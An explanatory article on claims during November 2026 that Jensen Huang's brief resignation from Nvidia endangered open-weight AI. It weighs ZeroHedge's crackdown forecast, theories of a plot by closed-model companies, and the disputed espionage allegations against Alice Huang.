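# Claims that Jensen Huang's resignation from Nvidia threatened open-weight AI, November 2026

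## Open-weight models and Huang's eleven days out of office

Jensen Huang, co-founder and chief executive of the American chip company Nvidia, resigned on 12 November 2026, and the board reinstated him on 23 November. During those eleven days, commentators argued that open-weight AI, meaning models that anyone can download and run, had lost its strongest corporate defender. The financial website ZeroHedge went further, linking reports about Nvidia chips promised to DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open models, to a coming federal crackdown on such models and the hardware that runs them. Commentators used "federal crackdown" as a general term for federal limits on open models, which could mean a ban on publishing certain models, a rule about who may use them, or tighter control of chip sales, among other measures.

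### Weights, and what it means to publish them

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training, and together they determine its behaviour. A language model turns text into numbers, combines these with its weights in a long series of multiplications and additions, and produces a probability for each word or word fragment that might come next. The weights start out more or less random, and training adjusts them a little at a time, over an enormous quantity of text, until the predictions become useful. The finished weights are stored in a set of files. The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion weights. Anyone who has the files and enough computing power can run the trained model to get answers, which is called inference.

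An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify, whether or not its training data and code are public. Closed models, such as OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude, are available only through a service run by the developer or a licensed provider, and their weights stay on servers that the developer or its partners control.

Many people call any downloadable model "open source", but specialists usually mean something stricter. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a guest lecture at Harvard by a researcher who builds such models, reserves the term for releases that include the training data and code along with the weights. Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, and OLMo, from the non-profit institute Ai2, meet that standard. A user who has only the weights can run a model and train it further, but cannot inspect its training data or repeat the original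 training. Lambert treats openness as a spectrum and gives Nvidia's Nemotron models as the prime example of the middle, since the company publishes much, but not all, of their training data.

Open weights can also come with legal conditions. Some developers use permissive licences, which let anyone use, change and sell the model if they keep the licence notice. Others write their own terms and may forbid certain uses or ask large commercial users to sign a separate agreement. Lambert notes that courts have not yet tested many of these terms.

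If the maker of a closed model finds a dangerous flaw, it can change the model, block a user or switch the service off. The developer of an open-weight model cannot take back copies that people have already downloaded, even by deleting the original files, because each copy is complete and works without a connection to the developer. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, an essay for Tech Policy Press, calls this the lack of a "kill switch". Hedlin adds that users can often remove the guardrails that developers train into a model to stop people from using it for hacking or for building a biological weapon. A licence may prohibit this, but the developer can enforce it only against people it can find and sue.

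For the same reason, a government has no practical way to erase the copies already in circulation, so any measure against open models has to target future releases, the businesses that host or use the models, or the chips. This is one reason arguments about open models so quickly become arguments about hardware.

### Who makes the leading open models

Most of the capable open-weight models of late 2026 are Chinese. Hedlin names four models, listed below with the licence terms Lambert gives for each model or its family.

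| Developer | Model | Licence terms |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 | Own licence; inference services above $20 million need a separate agreement |
| Zhipu | GLM-5.3 | Own licence; security review above $10 billion |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | MIT (permissive) |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.8 | Apache 2.0 (permissive) |

American companies publish weights too. OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, Google offers Gemma 4 under a permissive licence, Meta has an open version of its Muse Spark model, and Nvidia has Nemotron. Hedlin cites a count of 59 significant American models in 2025 and 35 Chinese ones. But American developers mostly keep their best models closed, while the leading Chinese developers publish theirs.

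Open models trail the best closed ones by some months. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, estimated that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind in cyber capabilities, which include finding and exploiting flaws in software. Hedlin, who reports the figure, also writes that the general gap between open models and the best American closed ones is narrowing. By November the institute's estimate was dated, because Zhipu had released GLM-5.3 in August and the closed developers had also advanced. The estimate also covers only one skill, and a model can be close to the frontier in one kind of work and well behind it in another. Still, because the lag is only months, downloadable models will probably match today's closed models within a year or so, which worries people who want to restrict open weights.

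Hedlin points out that open models are often cheaper, and that a business or research group can adapt one to its own task and keep its private data on its own machines. Those machines need chips, so Nvidia has a commercial stake in open models. Lambert lists several motives for supporting open models, including big companies' wish to "commoditize their complements", or drive down the price of whatever customers need alongside the company's own product. A free model complements a chip in this way, because a customer who spends less on the model has more left to spend on hardware to run it.

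### Megaspeed and Alice Huang

The trouble that led to Huang's resignation began with an Nvidia customer, Megaspeed International, and on its face had nothing to do with open models. Megaspeed is a Singapore company that rents computing power to other companies to train and run AI. It started in 2015 as 7Road International and took its present name in March 2023. According to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026), a Reuters report based on business filings, Megaspeed's assets grew from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024. Its revenue rose from zero to $294 million in the same year, and it made a loss. Swiftdata, a Singapore company founded in October 2023, owns all of Megaspeed.

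US export controls require a licence to send listed goods or technology to certain countries or buyers. They restrict sales of Nvidia's most advanced chips to China, and American investigators suspected Megaspeed of helping Chinese users get them. *Who is Alice Huang, the Chinese exec accused of spying* (2026), an article from the news agency AFP published in the Straits Times, cites a New York Times report that the American inquiry began in 2024. In October 2025 the Singapore police announced their own investigation into suspected breaches of domestic law, after a US senator had asked the Commerce Department to investigate whether Megaspeed had diverted Nvidia chips. Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, so the two inquiries concern different laws and could end differently.

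Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing throughout. In December 2025 it called Bloomberg News reports about the Singapore investigation misleading. In mid-November 2026 it again denied breaking export rules, according to Constantin (2026) in *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in August 2025*.

Alice Huang, whose Chinese name is Huang Le, is a Chinese citizen and former Megaspeed executive. She is not related to Jensen Huang. According to media reports cited by AsiaOne, she was managing director for eight months, until late 2023. But in a statement quoted in Associated Press' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025 as company conducts internal probe* (2026), Megaspeed says she left on 30 August 2025. Both dates can be right if she stayed on in another position. Constantin reports that Singapore's authorities say she downplayed her role.

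The New York Times reported on 29 October 2026 that American officials had concluded that Alice Huang was a Chinese intelligence asset, and that surveillance of her had revealed a close relationship with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Its sources were people briefed on the surveillance. Political Wire's *Nvidia Chief Is Seen as Target of Chinese Spy Plot* (2026) reproduces the passage. A second round of reports in early November alleged that China's main intelligence agency had recruited her. Moon's *China's main intelligence agency reportedly recruited the spy who targeted NVIDIA's CEO* (2026) summarised those reports on 7 November.

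These remain allegations. Some commentators dispute them, and at least one government has contradicted part of the coverage. The Wall Street Journal had reported that Singapore was concerned about Alice Huang's ties to Jensen Huang and was looking into her alleged links to Chinese intelligence. According to AsiaOne, Singapore's home affairs ministry replied in October that no official had said this and that it had conducted no such investigation of her. The ministry also confirmed that the inquiry into Megaspeed was continuing. Its denial does not affect the American officials' conclusion, which they based on their own surveillance.

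### The resignation, the refusal and the return

The board at first supported Huang. On Sunday 8 November Nvidia announced that a committee of independent directors would oversee an investigation into reports that a foreign intelligence service had targeted him. The directors said they had confidence in Huang and no reason to believe the affair had compromised national security or Nvidia's secrets. Huang apologised to employees the same day for being unfaithful to his wife. On 10 November the independent directors hired Joon H. Kim, a former acting US attorney in New York, and his law firm to conduct the investigation.

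The confidence lasted four days. On Thursday 12 November, Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's president, chief executive and director, with immediate effect. CBS News reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in wake of affair* that the board had been preparing to oust him, and that President Trump had said that week that the FBI was investigating the personal and business ties between the two Huangs. Nvidia appointed its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, as interim chief executive and began looking for a permanent one inside and outside the company. Harvey Jones, a former chief executive of the chip-design software company Synopsys, became the board's first chair.

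The board thanked Huang at length in its announcement but gave no reason for his departure. News organisations attributed it to the affair and the alleged spying, which had been reported on throughout the previous two weeks, and the timing makes that the obvious explanation. But the board had not ruled out other explanations, and some commentators soon offered one.

Huang then offered to come back, but the directors turned him down on 17 November, the day Nvidia reported its quarterly results. Nolan (2026), in *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*, quotes Jones as saying that the board "does not intend" to bring Huang back, and AFP's *Jensen Huang returns as Nvidia CEO after US government input* (2026) reports that the directors were unanimous in this. At about the same time, Nvidia set up a standing board committee to oversee its national security policies and export-control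 compliance.

The refusal held for less than a week. By 20 November Trump was calling for Huang to get a second chance, and on Sunday 22 November he wrote on Truth Social that reinstatement would be best for the company and the country. According to Orton (2026), *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*, Trump told a PBS reporter by telephone on Monday morning that Huang was "back where he should be", moments before Nvidia had announced anything. Nvidia then announced that its board had voted unanimously to reinstate Huang as president, chief executive and director, effective at once. Kress went back to being chief financial officer only, and Jones stayed as chair.

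Nvidia gave two reasons for the decision. It said that after a series of meetings with Huang, the directors were satisfied with his candour and his ability to lead the company. It also said that input from "senior levels" of the US government had made them confident that his return posed no national security risk. AFP notes that Nvidia did not name the officials or disclose what they had told the board. Trump, citing the attorney general, said the government knew of nothing unlawful that Huang had done and saw no security risk in his return.

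The second ground is hard for an outsider to assess. The board's own investigators had been at work for less than two weeks and had not finished, so the assurance about national security came from the government, whose president had publicly asked for the outcome. The assurance may still be true. Investors welcomed the reinstatement, and AFP reported that Nvidia's shares rose about 26 per cent in early trading and the Nasdaq index more than five per cent. By the next day, critical attention had spread from Huang to the board, according to Associated Press' *Nvidia board joins Jensen Huang under scrutiny after reinstating embattled CEO* (2026).

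The inquiries continued after Huang's reinstatement. Nvidia has promised that the independent directors will finish their investigation, with Huang's cooperation, and that the company will keep cooperating with the current government investigations. It is also looking for a chief compliance officer, a new post. Trump welcomed Huang back and urged the company to continue what he described as a thorough internal investigation of its compliance with export controls. The board had given its investigators a somewhat different subject on 8 November, the alleged intelligence effort against Huang. The export-control question may matter more to customers in Asia and to the developers who rent Nvidia's chips there.

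### Three separate claims

What commentators said about open models during those eleven days comes down to three claims, and they do not stand or fall together.

One claim is a forecast that Huang's departure made federal limits on open models more likely. ZeroHedge is its main source. It holds only if officials wanted such limits and Huang was a real obstacle to them. People were already discussing a ban before he resigned. In September, Hedlin mentioned that some AI safety experts expected one "before too long", and argued against it. So talk of a ban in November is not evidence that his departure caused that talk.

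Another claim is that Huang lost his job because he supported open models, and that the affair and the spying allegation were a pretext. This could be true even if no restriction on open models ever followed. It could also be false while the forecast about Washington was right, since Huang's departure over a private scandal could still deprive open models of an advocate there.

The third claim is that open models would lose the funding and public political support that a very large American company can provide. This damage would not require a new law, because a developer that cannot pay for its next training run stops publishing models.

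The forecast about Washington and the claim about lost support both assumed that Huang was gone for good. Since his return on 23 November, they have needed another basis, perhaps the investigations or a weaker standing in Washington. The claim about motive concerns events that had taken place by 12 November, so his return does not make it out of date, but anyone who still holds it has to explain why the same board took him back.

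## ZeroHedge's claim that the resignation clears the way for a federal crackdown

The forecast that Huang's departure would bring federal limits on open models comes mainly from a ZeroHedge article, *The Last Man Defending 'Open' AI Just Left The Building* (2026). The site, founded in 2009, is known for gloomy market forecasts and distrust of governments, central banks and large news organisations. It publishes its own articles under the pseudonym Tyler Durden, a character in *Fight Club*. Bloomberg News reported in 2016 that three men had been behind the name, one of whom had just left. Readers therefore cannot look up who wrote the November article, what that person has predicted before, or whether they have invested in the companies concerned.

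On social media, ZeroHedge condensed the argument into a warning that people without their own open-weight system "soon won't be able to" set one up. Such a system consists of a downloaded model and a computer that can run it.

### The argument in six steps

Set out in order, ZeroHedge's reasoning is as follows:

1. Huang was the strongest voice for open models in Washington.
2. Nobody of equal weight replaces him.
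3. The report about Nvidia chips promised to DeepSeek supplies a villain the public can picture.
4. Companies that sell closed models gain from restrictions on open ones.
5. Restrictions on open models therefore become easier to pass.
6. Private use of open models will therefore soon end.

The claims about Huang's role and the closed companies' interests describe how things stood in November, so evidence from before the resignation can test them. The DeepSeek step combines a news report with a guess about how the public will react. The other three steps are predictions.

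ZeroHedge wrote that the facts were real but the conclusion was interpretation, and that nobody need have planned the scandal. Its forecast is therefore separate from the claim that someone removed Huang on purpose. Le Pogam (2026) took a similar position in *Make no mistake*, a post on X circulating by the evening of 12 November. The post accepted that the investigation should run its course and called the scandal "a lever" for taking control of AI. ZeroHedge's caveat is reasonable, but its social media line states the conclusion much more firmly, and someone who saw only that line would take the end of private use as settled.

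### The motive story is older than the scandal

ZeroHedge had already described the motive in September, in *Here Lies The Motive: AI Leaders' Cunning Plan Exposed*, at least four weeks before the New York Times reported the spying allegation. So it did not invent the motive to explain Huang's fall. But his fall is not evidence for the motive either, because ZeroHedge fitted the event into a theory it already held and could have done the same with many others, such as an ordinary retirement.

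Talk of restrictions goes back at least to July, when ZeroHedge also wrote about Huang's open letter defending open weights. James (2026) reported on 24 July in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* that the companies had signed while Washington was weighing a ban on Chinese AI models. Masnick (2026) writes in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* that Nvidia put the letter together in response to a possible Trump administration attempt to ban or limit open-weight models. According to Le Pogam, the letter was the subject of Huang's first post on X.

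The letter supports ZeroHedge's view of Huang as a leading defender of open models, since his company organised the campaign. It does not support the "last man" of the November headline, because two dozen other companies signed at the start and Masnick reports that OpenAI and Google joined days later. Huang may still have had more influence than all of them, since signing a letter requires little commitment and the head of Nvidia could get a hearing from the president, but the list of signatures cannot establish whether he did.

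### Whether closed-model companies want restrictions

The commercial logic of ZeroHedge's fourth step is that a customer who cannot use a free model is more likely to pay for a closed one. Slashdot's *Jensen Huang's Fall Hits 'Open' Models In Boost to Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) quotes a Financial Times report that Huang's exit could strengthen both companies. However, the Financial Times gave a different reason, which was the loss of a champion who had put Nvidia's money behind open models.

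The companies' conduct is harder to fit to the theory. OpenAI and Google sell closed models, yet they signed the letter. They also publish open models, which a general restriction would cover. Both signed only after their absence had attracted attention, so they may have done so partly out of embarrassment.

Anthropic fits ZeroHedge's theory better, because it has released no open-weight models and did not sign the letter. On 27 July, Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*, described it as the only major AI lab that still hadn't signed. SiliconANGLE published *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) a day later. Iaso (2026), in *Anthropic posted cringe on main*, a hostile blog post, quotes Anthropic as saying it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". Anthropic wants mandatory safety testing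 for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. It also wants the government to act against chip smuggling and industrial-scale distillation, which is the training of one model on another's outputs.

Iaso and Masnick both think this is effectively a ban. Whether they are right depends on what the test would measure. If examiners tested a model only as its developer released it, an open model could pass on the same terms as a closed one. If they also checked whether users could remove the safeguards afterwards, most open models would probably fail, because users often can. Anthropic could sincerely oppose a ban and still support a test that few open models would pass. So ZeroHedge has a point about where a closed-model company's proposals might lead, even though Anthropic denies the intention.

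Closed-model companies also have reason to fear a government with more power over AI releases, even if it targets their competitors first. Constantin notes that in June the federal government pulled Fable 5, one of Anthropic's closed models, and that Anthropic then argued much the same case as the July letter.

### A Chinese villain and a friendly president

ZeroHedge's prediction that nobody would replace Huang failed when he returned, unless he came back with less influence. Reporting on his return suggests that he did not, at least with the White House. Raw Story's *Rubio 'particularly angry' after being cut out of Trump's secret maneuver* (2026) relays a CBS News report that Trump worked behind the scenes to put Huang back in charge, without telling Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and national security adviser. Any bill against open models would go to Trump for signature. His support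 for Huang does not show that he would veto such a bill, but it counts against the theory that Huang's loss of influence clears the way for a crackdown.

The idea that a villain, such as an unpopular Chinese company, can help a restriction pass has better support. Masnick compares the July campaign against Chinese models with the earlier one against TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, and finds nearly identical arguments about national security. The TikTok campaign succeeded, at least in Congress, which passed a law in 2024 requiring the owner to sell the app or lose the American market.

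But Masnick was writing months before the DeepSeek report, so opponents of Chinese models already had their villain. Anger at a Chinese company also most naturally leads to measures against Chinese companies. The DeepSeek report, whether or not it is true, concerns who gets Nvidia's chips. Hindustan Times' *Marco Rubio's memo presented CIA report on Jensen Huang in stronger terms* (2026) suggested that the resignation could strengthen efforts in Congress to restrict China's access to those chips. Americans could still download any model under such a law. Supporters of open weights also use China to argue their own case. Nvidia, for example, titled its July letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. A politician who wants to beat DeepSeek could decide to subsidise American open models.

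Rubio's alleged role also complicates ZeroHedge's story. Citing unnamed sources, Klippenstein (2026) alleges in *Jensen Huang Spy Story Is a Hoax* that Rubio exaggerated preliminary intelligence about Alice Huang and so brought about Jensen Huang's fall. He calls Rubio a China hawk and a longtime foe of Jensen Huang. If the allegation is true, an opponent did exploit the affair, but his known quarrel with Huang was about China. This account could be true without any plan by the heads of closed-model companies.

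### Whether restrictions became easier to pass

Le Pogam's post makes a similar argument to ZeroHedge's and cites specific proposals. Le Pogam writes that the Democrats announced many AI bills after winning both chambers of Congress in early November. One congresswoman called for a pause on advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. A House bill would create a federal Department of AI to decide which companies may build advanced models. A senator wanted an AI Safety Board with mandatory standards, and others wanted mandatory testing before release. Le Pogam concludes that developers would need permission to release a model, and adds that unnamed analysts in Washington believed the scandal had ended Nvidia's ability to slow the bills.

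This helps connect Huang's departure to an actual restriction by identifying people who want to pass one. But the election had already changed who controls Congress before he resigned. If one of these proposals becomes law in 2027, the Democrats' victory will explain it at least as well as Huang's eleven days out of office. Crediting the resignation would require some evidence that particular legislators changed their position because Huang had left, or that Nvidia stopped lobbying against the bills while he was away.

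A weaker version of ZeroHedge's fifth step is still plausible. A company in the middle of a spying scandal lobbies less persuasively, and its opponents can bring it up at every hearing. That would make restrictions somewhat easier to pass while the scandal lasted.

### From "easier to pass" to "you won't be able to"

The last step of the argument does not follow, because something can become much easier and still be unlikely. Suppose, for illustration, that a restriction on open models had a one in ten chance of passing next year with Huang in office and a two in ten chance without him. His departure would have doubled the chance, but the restriction would still probably fail. If only half of the restrictions that might pass would affect people running models at home, the chance that private users lose anything would be one in ten.

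The measures under discussion also bind different people, and most of them do not apply to private users at all.

| Measure | Whom it binds | What a private person in the US could still set up |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on Chinese models | Hosts, businesses or all users, depending on the wording | American open models |
| Mandatory testing before release | Developers | Models already published, and new ones that pass |
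| Federal permission to build advanced models | Developers | Models already published, and new ones from approved developers |
| Tighter limits on chip exports to China | Chip sellers and foreign buyers | Any open model |

Only the most broadly worded ban on Chinese models would forbid people from running a model at home. Even then, they could use gpt-oss, Gemma or Nemotron, though they would lose most of the capable open models, which are Chinese. Rules on testing or permission could also reduce the supply of new models, so someone setting up a system in 2028 might have to use weights from 2026. ZeroHedge could defend a forecast that private users will keep existing models while falling further behind closed ones, but its social media line predicts much more.

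To prevent people from setting up an open model at all, the government would have to stop them from getting the files or a machine to run them on. A law against possessing or sharing weights would deter companies and cautious individuals, but other people could still pass on the copies already in circulation. ZeroHedge also predicts a crackdown on hardware, and a limit on the chips that individuals may buy would affect newcomers more directly than anything in the table. That would be a separate measure with its own opponents, including companies that sell computers, and people who support a rule about publishing models would not necessarily support it.

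The TikTok law shows that a restriction can become law without ending people's access. The app went offline in the United States for less than a day in January 2025. Trump then repeatedly delayed enforcement while his administration arranged a sale, and Americans kept using the app. TikTok also depends on app stores and servers whose operators a government can pressure, whereas a downloaded model works without either.

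Events since the article give ZeroHedge's forecast little support, though a few weeks cannot refute a forecast that says only "soon". On 3 December Martindale (2026), in *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington, including Nemotron 4 Super*, reported that Nvidia had launched new open models at its conference in the capital under the slogan "own your own intelligence". The company was urging customers to run the models locally, which ZeroHedge had expected to end. The launch followed an American effort to close the routes used to smuggle Nvidia chips to China, so enforcement against chip smuggling coincided with the promotion of open models at home.

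## The claim that Huang was removed because of open models

ZeroHedge accepted that Huang's fall could have happened without anyone planning it. Other commentators argued that someone had planned it, and that the affair and the spying allegation were a pretext for removing him because he was giving away the kind of models that closed companies sell.

### Sacks, Manidis and Raymond

David Sacks discussed the resignation on *All-In*, a podcast he hosts with three other technology investors. The discussion was prompted by a post by Will Manidis, co-founder of the health-care AI company ScienceIO. Sacks said safety groups aligned with Anthropic were jubilant, and asked who would now defend or finance open source. Sacks is a venture capitalist whom Trump chose in December 2024 as his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of spreading fear to get regulation that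 suited it. His firm invests in software start-ups, many of which benefit from cheap models.

The remark about jubilation describes a reaction, and people can be delighted by something they did not cause. Anthropic's allies also had a second reason to be pleased. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Why Jensen Huang's return at Nvidia spells trouble for Anthropic* (2026) summarises an interview with the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson, who says Huang and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disagree about chip exports to China as well as open weights. Someone cheering Huang's exit in mid-November might have been thinking mainly of chip exports.

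A full account of why Huang was supposedly removed was circulating by 14 November. That day, *OP-ED* (2026) in The Gilmer Mirror, a small Texas newspaper, carried a post from X under the headline "This is why they took down Jensen Huang". The post said the story began four months earlier, when Huang supposedly revealed that he was about to break the closed-model monopoly.

Eric Raymond made the best-known version of the claim in December, after Huang was back in office. Raymond wrote *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, an influential essay on open-source software, and co-founded the Open Source Initiative in 1998. His post began by claiming that the takedown had nothing to do with national security or chip smuggling and calling that explanation "a blind", according to RealClearPolitics' *What Was Really Behind the Failed Huang Takedown Attempt* (2026), which linked to the post on 7 December.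 Tyson (2026) reported the claim a day later in the Tom's Hardware article *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's open-weight AI push, not a sex scandal*. According to Tyson, Raymond called local AI the "worst nightmare" of OpenAI and Anthropic, and thought that people who fear an AI catastrophe had also influenced the move against Huang.

Raymond has campaigned for open source for almost thirty years and knows how software companies behave when a free product threatens them. That experience does not show who leaked what to the New York Times.

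Anthropic, at least, had a commercial motive. Olson notes that its shares fell below their initial offering price within a week of listing, and that cheaper open models were putting pressure on its business. The motive fits OpenAI less well, since it signed Huang's July letter. But many people had a motive to want Huang gone. For such a motive to have led to his removal, somebody at a closed-model company or a safety group would have had to supply the allegations, influence when they came out, or press Nvidia's board to act on them.

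### Where the allegations came from

Published accounts trace the spying allegation to the US government. Klippenstein, whose article is hostile to the spying story, writes that it began with routine surveillance of foreigners for technology theft. A summary of intercepted communications involving Alice Huang mentioned an unnamed American. American agencies normally hide such names, but officials can ask to see them, and this one was Jensen Huang. Political Wire's *Rubio Flagged Nvidia CEO’s Ties to Chinese Spy* (2026) quotes the New York Times as reporting that Marco Rubio then oversaw the drafting of a highly classified memo in the spring of 2026, which warned senior officials that Jensen Huang was close to a Chinese spy.

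An AI company does not hold intercepts of that kind, so the leak had to involve somebody with access to government secrets. Klippenstein alleges that it was Rubio, who declined several times to answer questions about his role. The reporting does not connect Anthropic, OpenAI or any safety group to the material, although the newspapers' sources are anonymous and one of them could in principle have been friendly with a closed-model company.

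The newspaper investigation also started well before the quarrel over open models. *How the NY Times broke its NVIDIA story* (Roush, 2026) excerpts an interview in which the Times reporter Tripp Mickle recalls that the paper "started to hear chatter in tech circles" about Megaspeed in August 2025. That chatter could have included a tip from a competitor, but the reporters then found more concrete evidence. A photograph on LinkedIn showed the two Huangs side by side at an industry party, and trade records showed very large shipments of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips from California to Malaysia. The Times published its first article on the pair in October 2025, when American officials were already investigating Megaspeed for smuggling.

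When Huang published his letter in July 2026, the Times had been working on the story for almost a year and the American inquiry had reportedly been under way since 2024, so neither can have been a response to the letter. Nvidia had released open models before then, so somebody could have resented Huang for them earlier, but the post in The Gilmer Mirror begins its timeline in July.

The leak may have had a newer motive than the inquiry it exposed, but a dispute over the inquiry itself is a more obvious one. *Nvidia Intervened in US Government Probe* (Yildirim, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, telephoned a Commerce Department undersecretary in late summer 2025 to ask whether the department's export-control bureau had been involved in Singapore's detention of Alice Huang. After the call, according to Bloomberg, the bureau's staff faced limits on investigating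 Megaspeed and had to send any request to Nvidia through the undersecretary. The Justice Department later asked the bureau to pause its case. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a similar account from the New York Times. Officials who had watched their case stall would have had a reason to talk to reporters that was unrelated to model weights. This is also a guess, but it is based on a reported dispute between people who had access to the facts.

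### Lambert's point about timing

Lambert (2026), in *Open-source AI without Jensen*, makes a narrower claim in an aside. He writes that Huang's affairs "were known", and that making them public "right after the midterm political swing, took down the king". Although Lambert considered the resignation a major setback for American open models, he does not name a culprit. He complains that timing now drives the news more than the availability of information does, and gives the earlier outcry over safety culture at the top AI labs as another example. That outcry hurt the closed companies, so his explanation fits poorly with a plot by them.

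The dates partly support him. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang was targeted by a Chinese spy* (Deutscher, 2026) covered the first Times report about the alleged spy on 29 October, five days before the election of 3 November. But the most damaging reports came after the election. On 8 November, the Times described the relationship as an affair and revealed Rubio's part in the memo. Three days later it reported, citing Nvidia employees, that Huang had also had an affair with an executive who reported directly to him. Huang resigned the next day.

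Some officials had known of the relationship with Alice Huang since at least the spring, and some employees evidently knew of the other one, but the public did not. The directors may not have known everything either. News of the memo caused uproar among board members, according to a Reuters report carried in AsiaOne's *US officials divided over Chinese spying allegations following Jensen Huang's return* (2026), which would be hard to explain if they had already known what was in it. The content of the reports seems to have mattered at least as much as their timing.

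### What moved the board

Nvidia's directors gave no reason when they announced the resignation, which leaves room for the theory. But according to AsiaOne, board members asked whether Huang had known that the person he was having an affair with was passing information to China. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns amid investigation* (Revell, Kazin and Betz, 2026) connects his departure with the internal investigation into that relationship. The second reported affair increased the calls for him to step down, according to *What we know after Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia's CEO* (Grantham-Philips, 2026).

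Either matter could lead a board to remove a chief executive. A board has to take an alleged foreign intelligence operation seriously even before there is proof, and a relationship with a direct subordinate raises questions of favouritism and legal liability at any company. The directors did not need another motive, though this does not rule one out.

Huang's return is a better test of the claim. Raymond's version can explain it as a plot that failed because Trump intervened. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a weekly newsletter roundup, collects the reports of how it happened. The president joined the board meeting by telephone, according to The Information. Semafor reported that before the vote, the vice president told the directors that the attorney general had found no evidence of wrongdoing. This would naturally change the minds of directors who had been worried about national security, but it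 would have been irrelevant to any who wanted to stop Nvidia's support for open models. Raymond's version therefore needs the extra assumption that those directors gave in to the president against their own wishes, which is possible, since he was putting pressure on them.

### Was Alice Huang an intelligence asset?

Raymond's claim of a "blind" would be easier to believe if the spying allegation were baseless. American officials do not dispute that Alice Huang was in contact with people associated with China's Ministry of State Security, its main civilian intelligence service. They disagree about whether the contact made her an asset, meaning a person who works for an intelligence service without being one of its officers.

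Anzalone's *Rubio Rewrote Intelligence About Jensen Huang’s Affair* (2026) quotes a Washington Post report of 13 November, in which a source familiar with the matter said Rubio had based the memo on a CIA report that he recast "in his own more assertive terms". Newsroom America's *Newsweek Reports White House Rift Over China Tech* (2026) relays a stronger version from Newsweek, in which Rubio also knew the memo would leak. It adds that the CIA was not yet convinced she was a spy. Newsweek credited the CIA's doubts to CNN, while Klippenstein credits them to the Post.

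Reuters gave the fullest account on 26 November, citing five people familiar with the discussions. The agencies had not formally debated their differences before Huang lost his job.

| Agency or official | Reported position | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Rubio's memo | Chinese intelligence had recruited her, potentially as an asset | AsiaOne |
| FBI | The intelligence does not show that she was an officer or an asset | AsiaOne |
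| CIA | No clear sign that she held or passed on sensitive security information, but new evidence may emerge | AsiaOne |
| Jay Clayton, director of national intelligence | Unclear whether she was an asset | AsiaOne |
| Todd Blanche, attorney general | The Justice Department has reached no conclusion about her | Klippenstein |

Klippenstein concludes that the spy story is a hoax. He argues that if counterintelligence officials had thought a Chinese agent was manipulating the head of Nvidia, the FBI would have warned him privately, and it never did. This fits the FBI's reported view of Alice Huang. His evidence from Singapore is weaker. He quotes the prime minister, Lawrence Wong, as saying that the authorities detained and investigated her and released her because there was "no basis for further prosecution". But Singapore's home affairs ministry had already said that it never investigated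 her alleged links to Chinese intelligence, so her release does not show that she had none.

The claim that the case was a hoax also became harder to defend in December. John Ratcliffe, the CIA director, discussed the case at a defence conference in California on 5 December. Republic World's *CIA Chief Flags China's Intelligence Links In Nvidia Chip Controversy* (2026) reports that he said Jensen Huang should have disclosed his ties to Alice Huang. In *Enough With the Implausible ‘Alice Huang Might Not Be a Spy’ Spin*, a piece for the conservative magazine National Review, Geraghty (2026) argues that the remarks undercut Huang's defenders. Geraghty reasons that if Alice Huang had never endangered national security, Ratcliffe would have had little reason to discuss her with the eight congressional leaders who receive the most sensitive briefings.

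Part of Ratcliffe's case, however, was that Chinese law obliges all Chinese nationals to share information with the intelligence services. That duty falls on more than a billion people, so it cannot show that one of them was a spy. According to AsiaOne, the CIA's own analysts cited the same law as the reason she was in touch with the ministry. On 8 December, *Nvidia Megaspeed executives kept in touch with China’s spy agency* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a New York Times finding that other Megaspeed executives had also been in contact with the agency, which may be stronger evidence. The finding makes the company look more worrying, but it also makes her own contacts look less unusual, since they may have been part of her job.

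China denies the espionage allegations. The Associated Press reports that outside lawyers are leading an internal investigation at Megaspeed. Reuters could not reach Alice Huang.

### Why a weak spying case does not point to open models

If the FBI is right that she was never an asset, Rubio's memo overstated the evidence. That would not show that he did so because of open models, and the reporting gives a different reason in some detail.

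In December 2025, Klippenstein writes, Huang persuaded Trump to let Nvidia sell its advanced H200 chips to China, with the US government taking 25 per cent of their value. Rubio and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, were furious. Their camp also wanted to blacklist Megaspeed, but the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, resisted. A former administration official told the Washington Post that Huang's opponents wanted to destroy his influence over the president. The Post called his exit "a huge victory" for officials who want a tougher China policy. Those officials then used their victory to pursue tighter chip controls. Newsroom America reports that the Commerce Department moved to close a loophole in the AI chip rules, and that the published rule named the Treasury and the National Security Council as having directed it.

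Two theories treat the spying story as a pretext, one about chip exports and one about open models. Both predict a weak spying case, so anyone who thought the chip theory five times as likely as the open-models theory before hearing of the FBI's doubts should still think so afterwards. Telling them apart would take different evidence, such as a message in which one of the leakers complained about Nemotron or the July letter.

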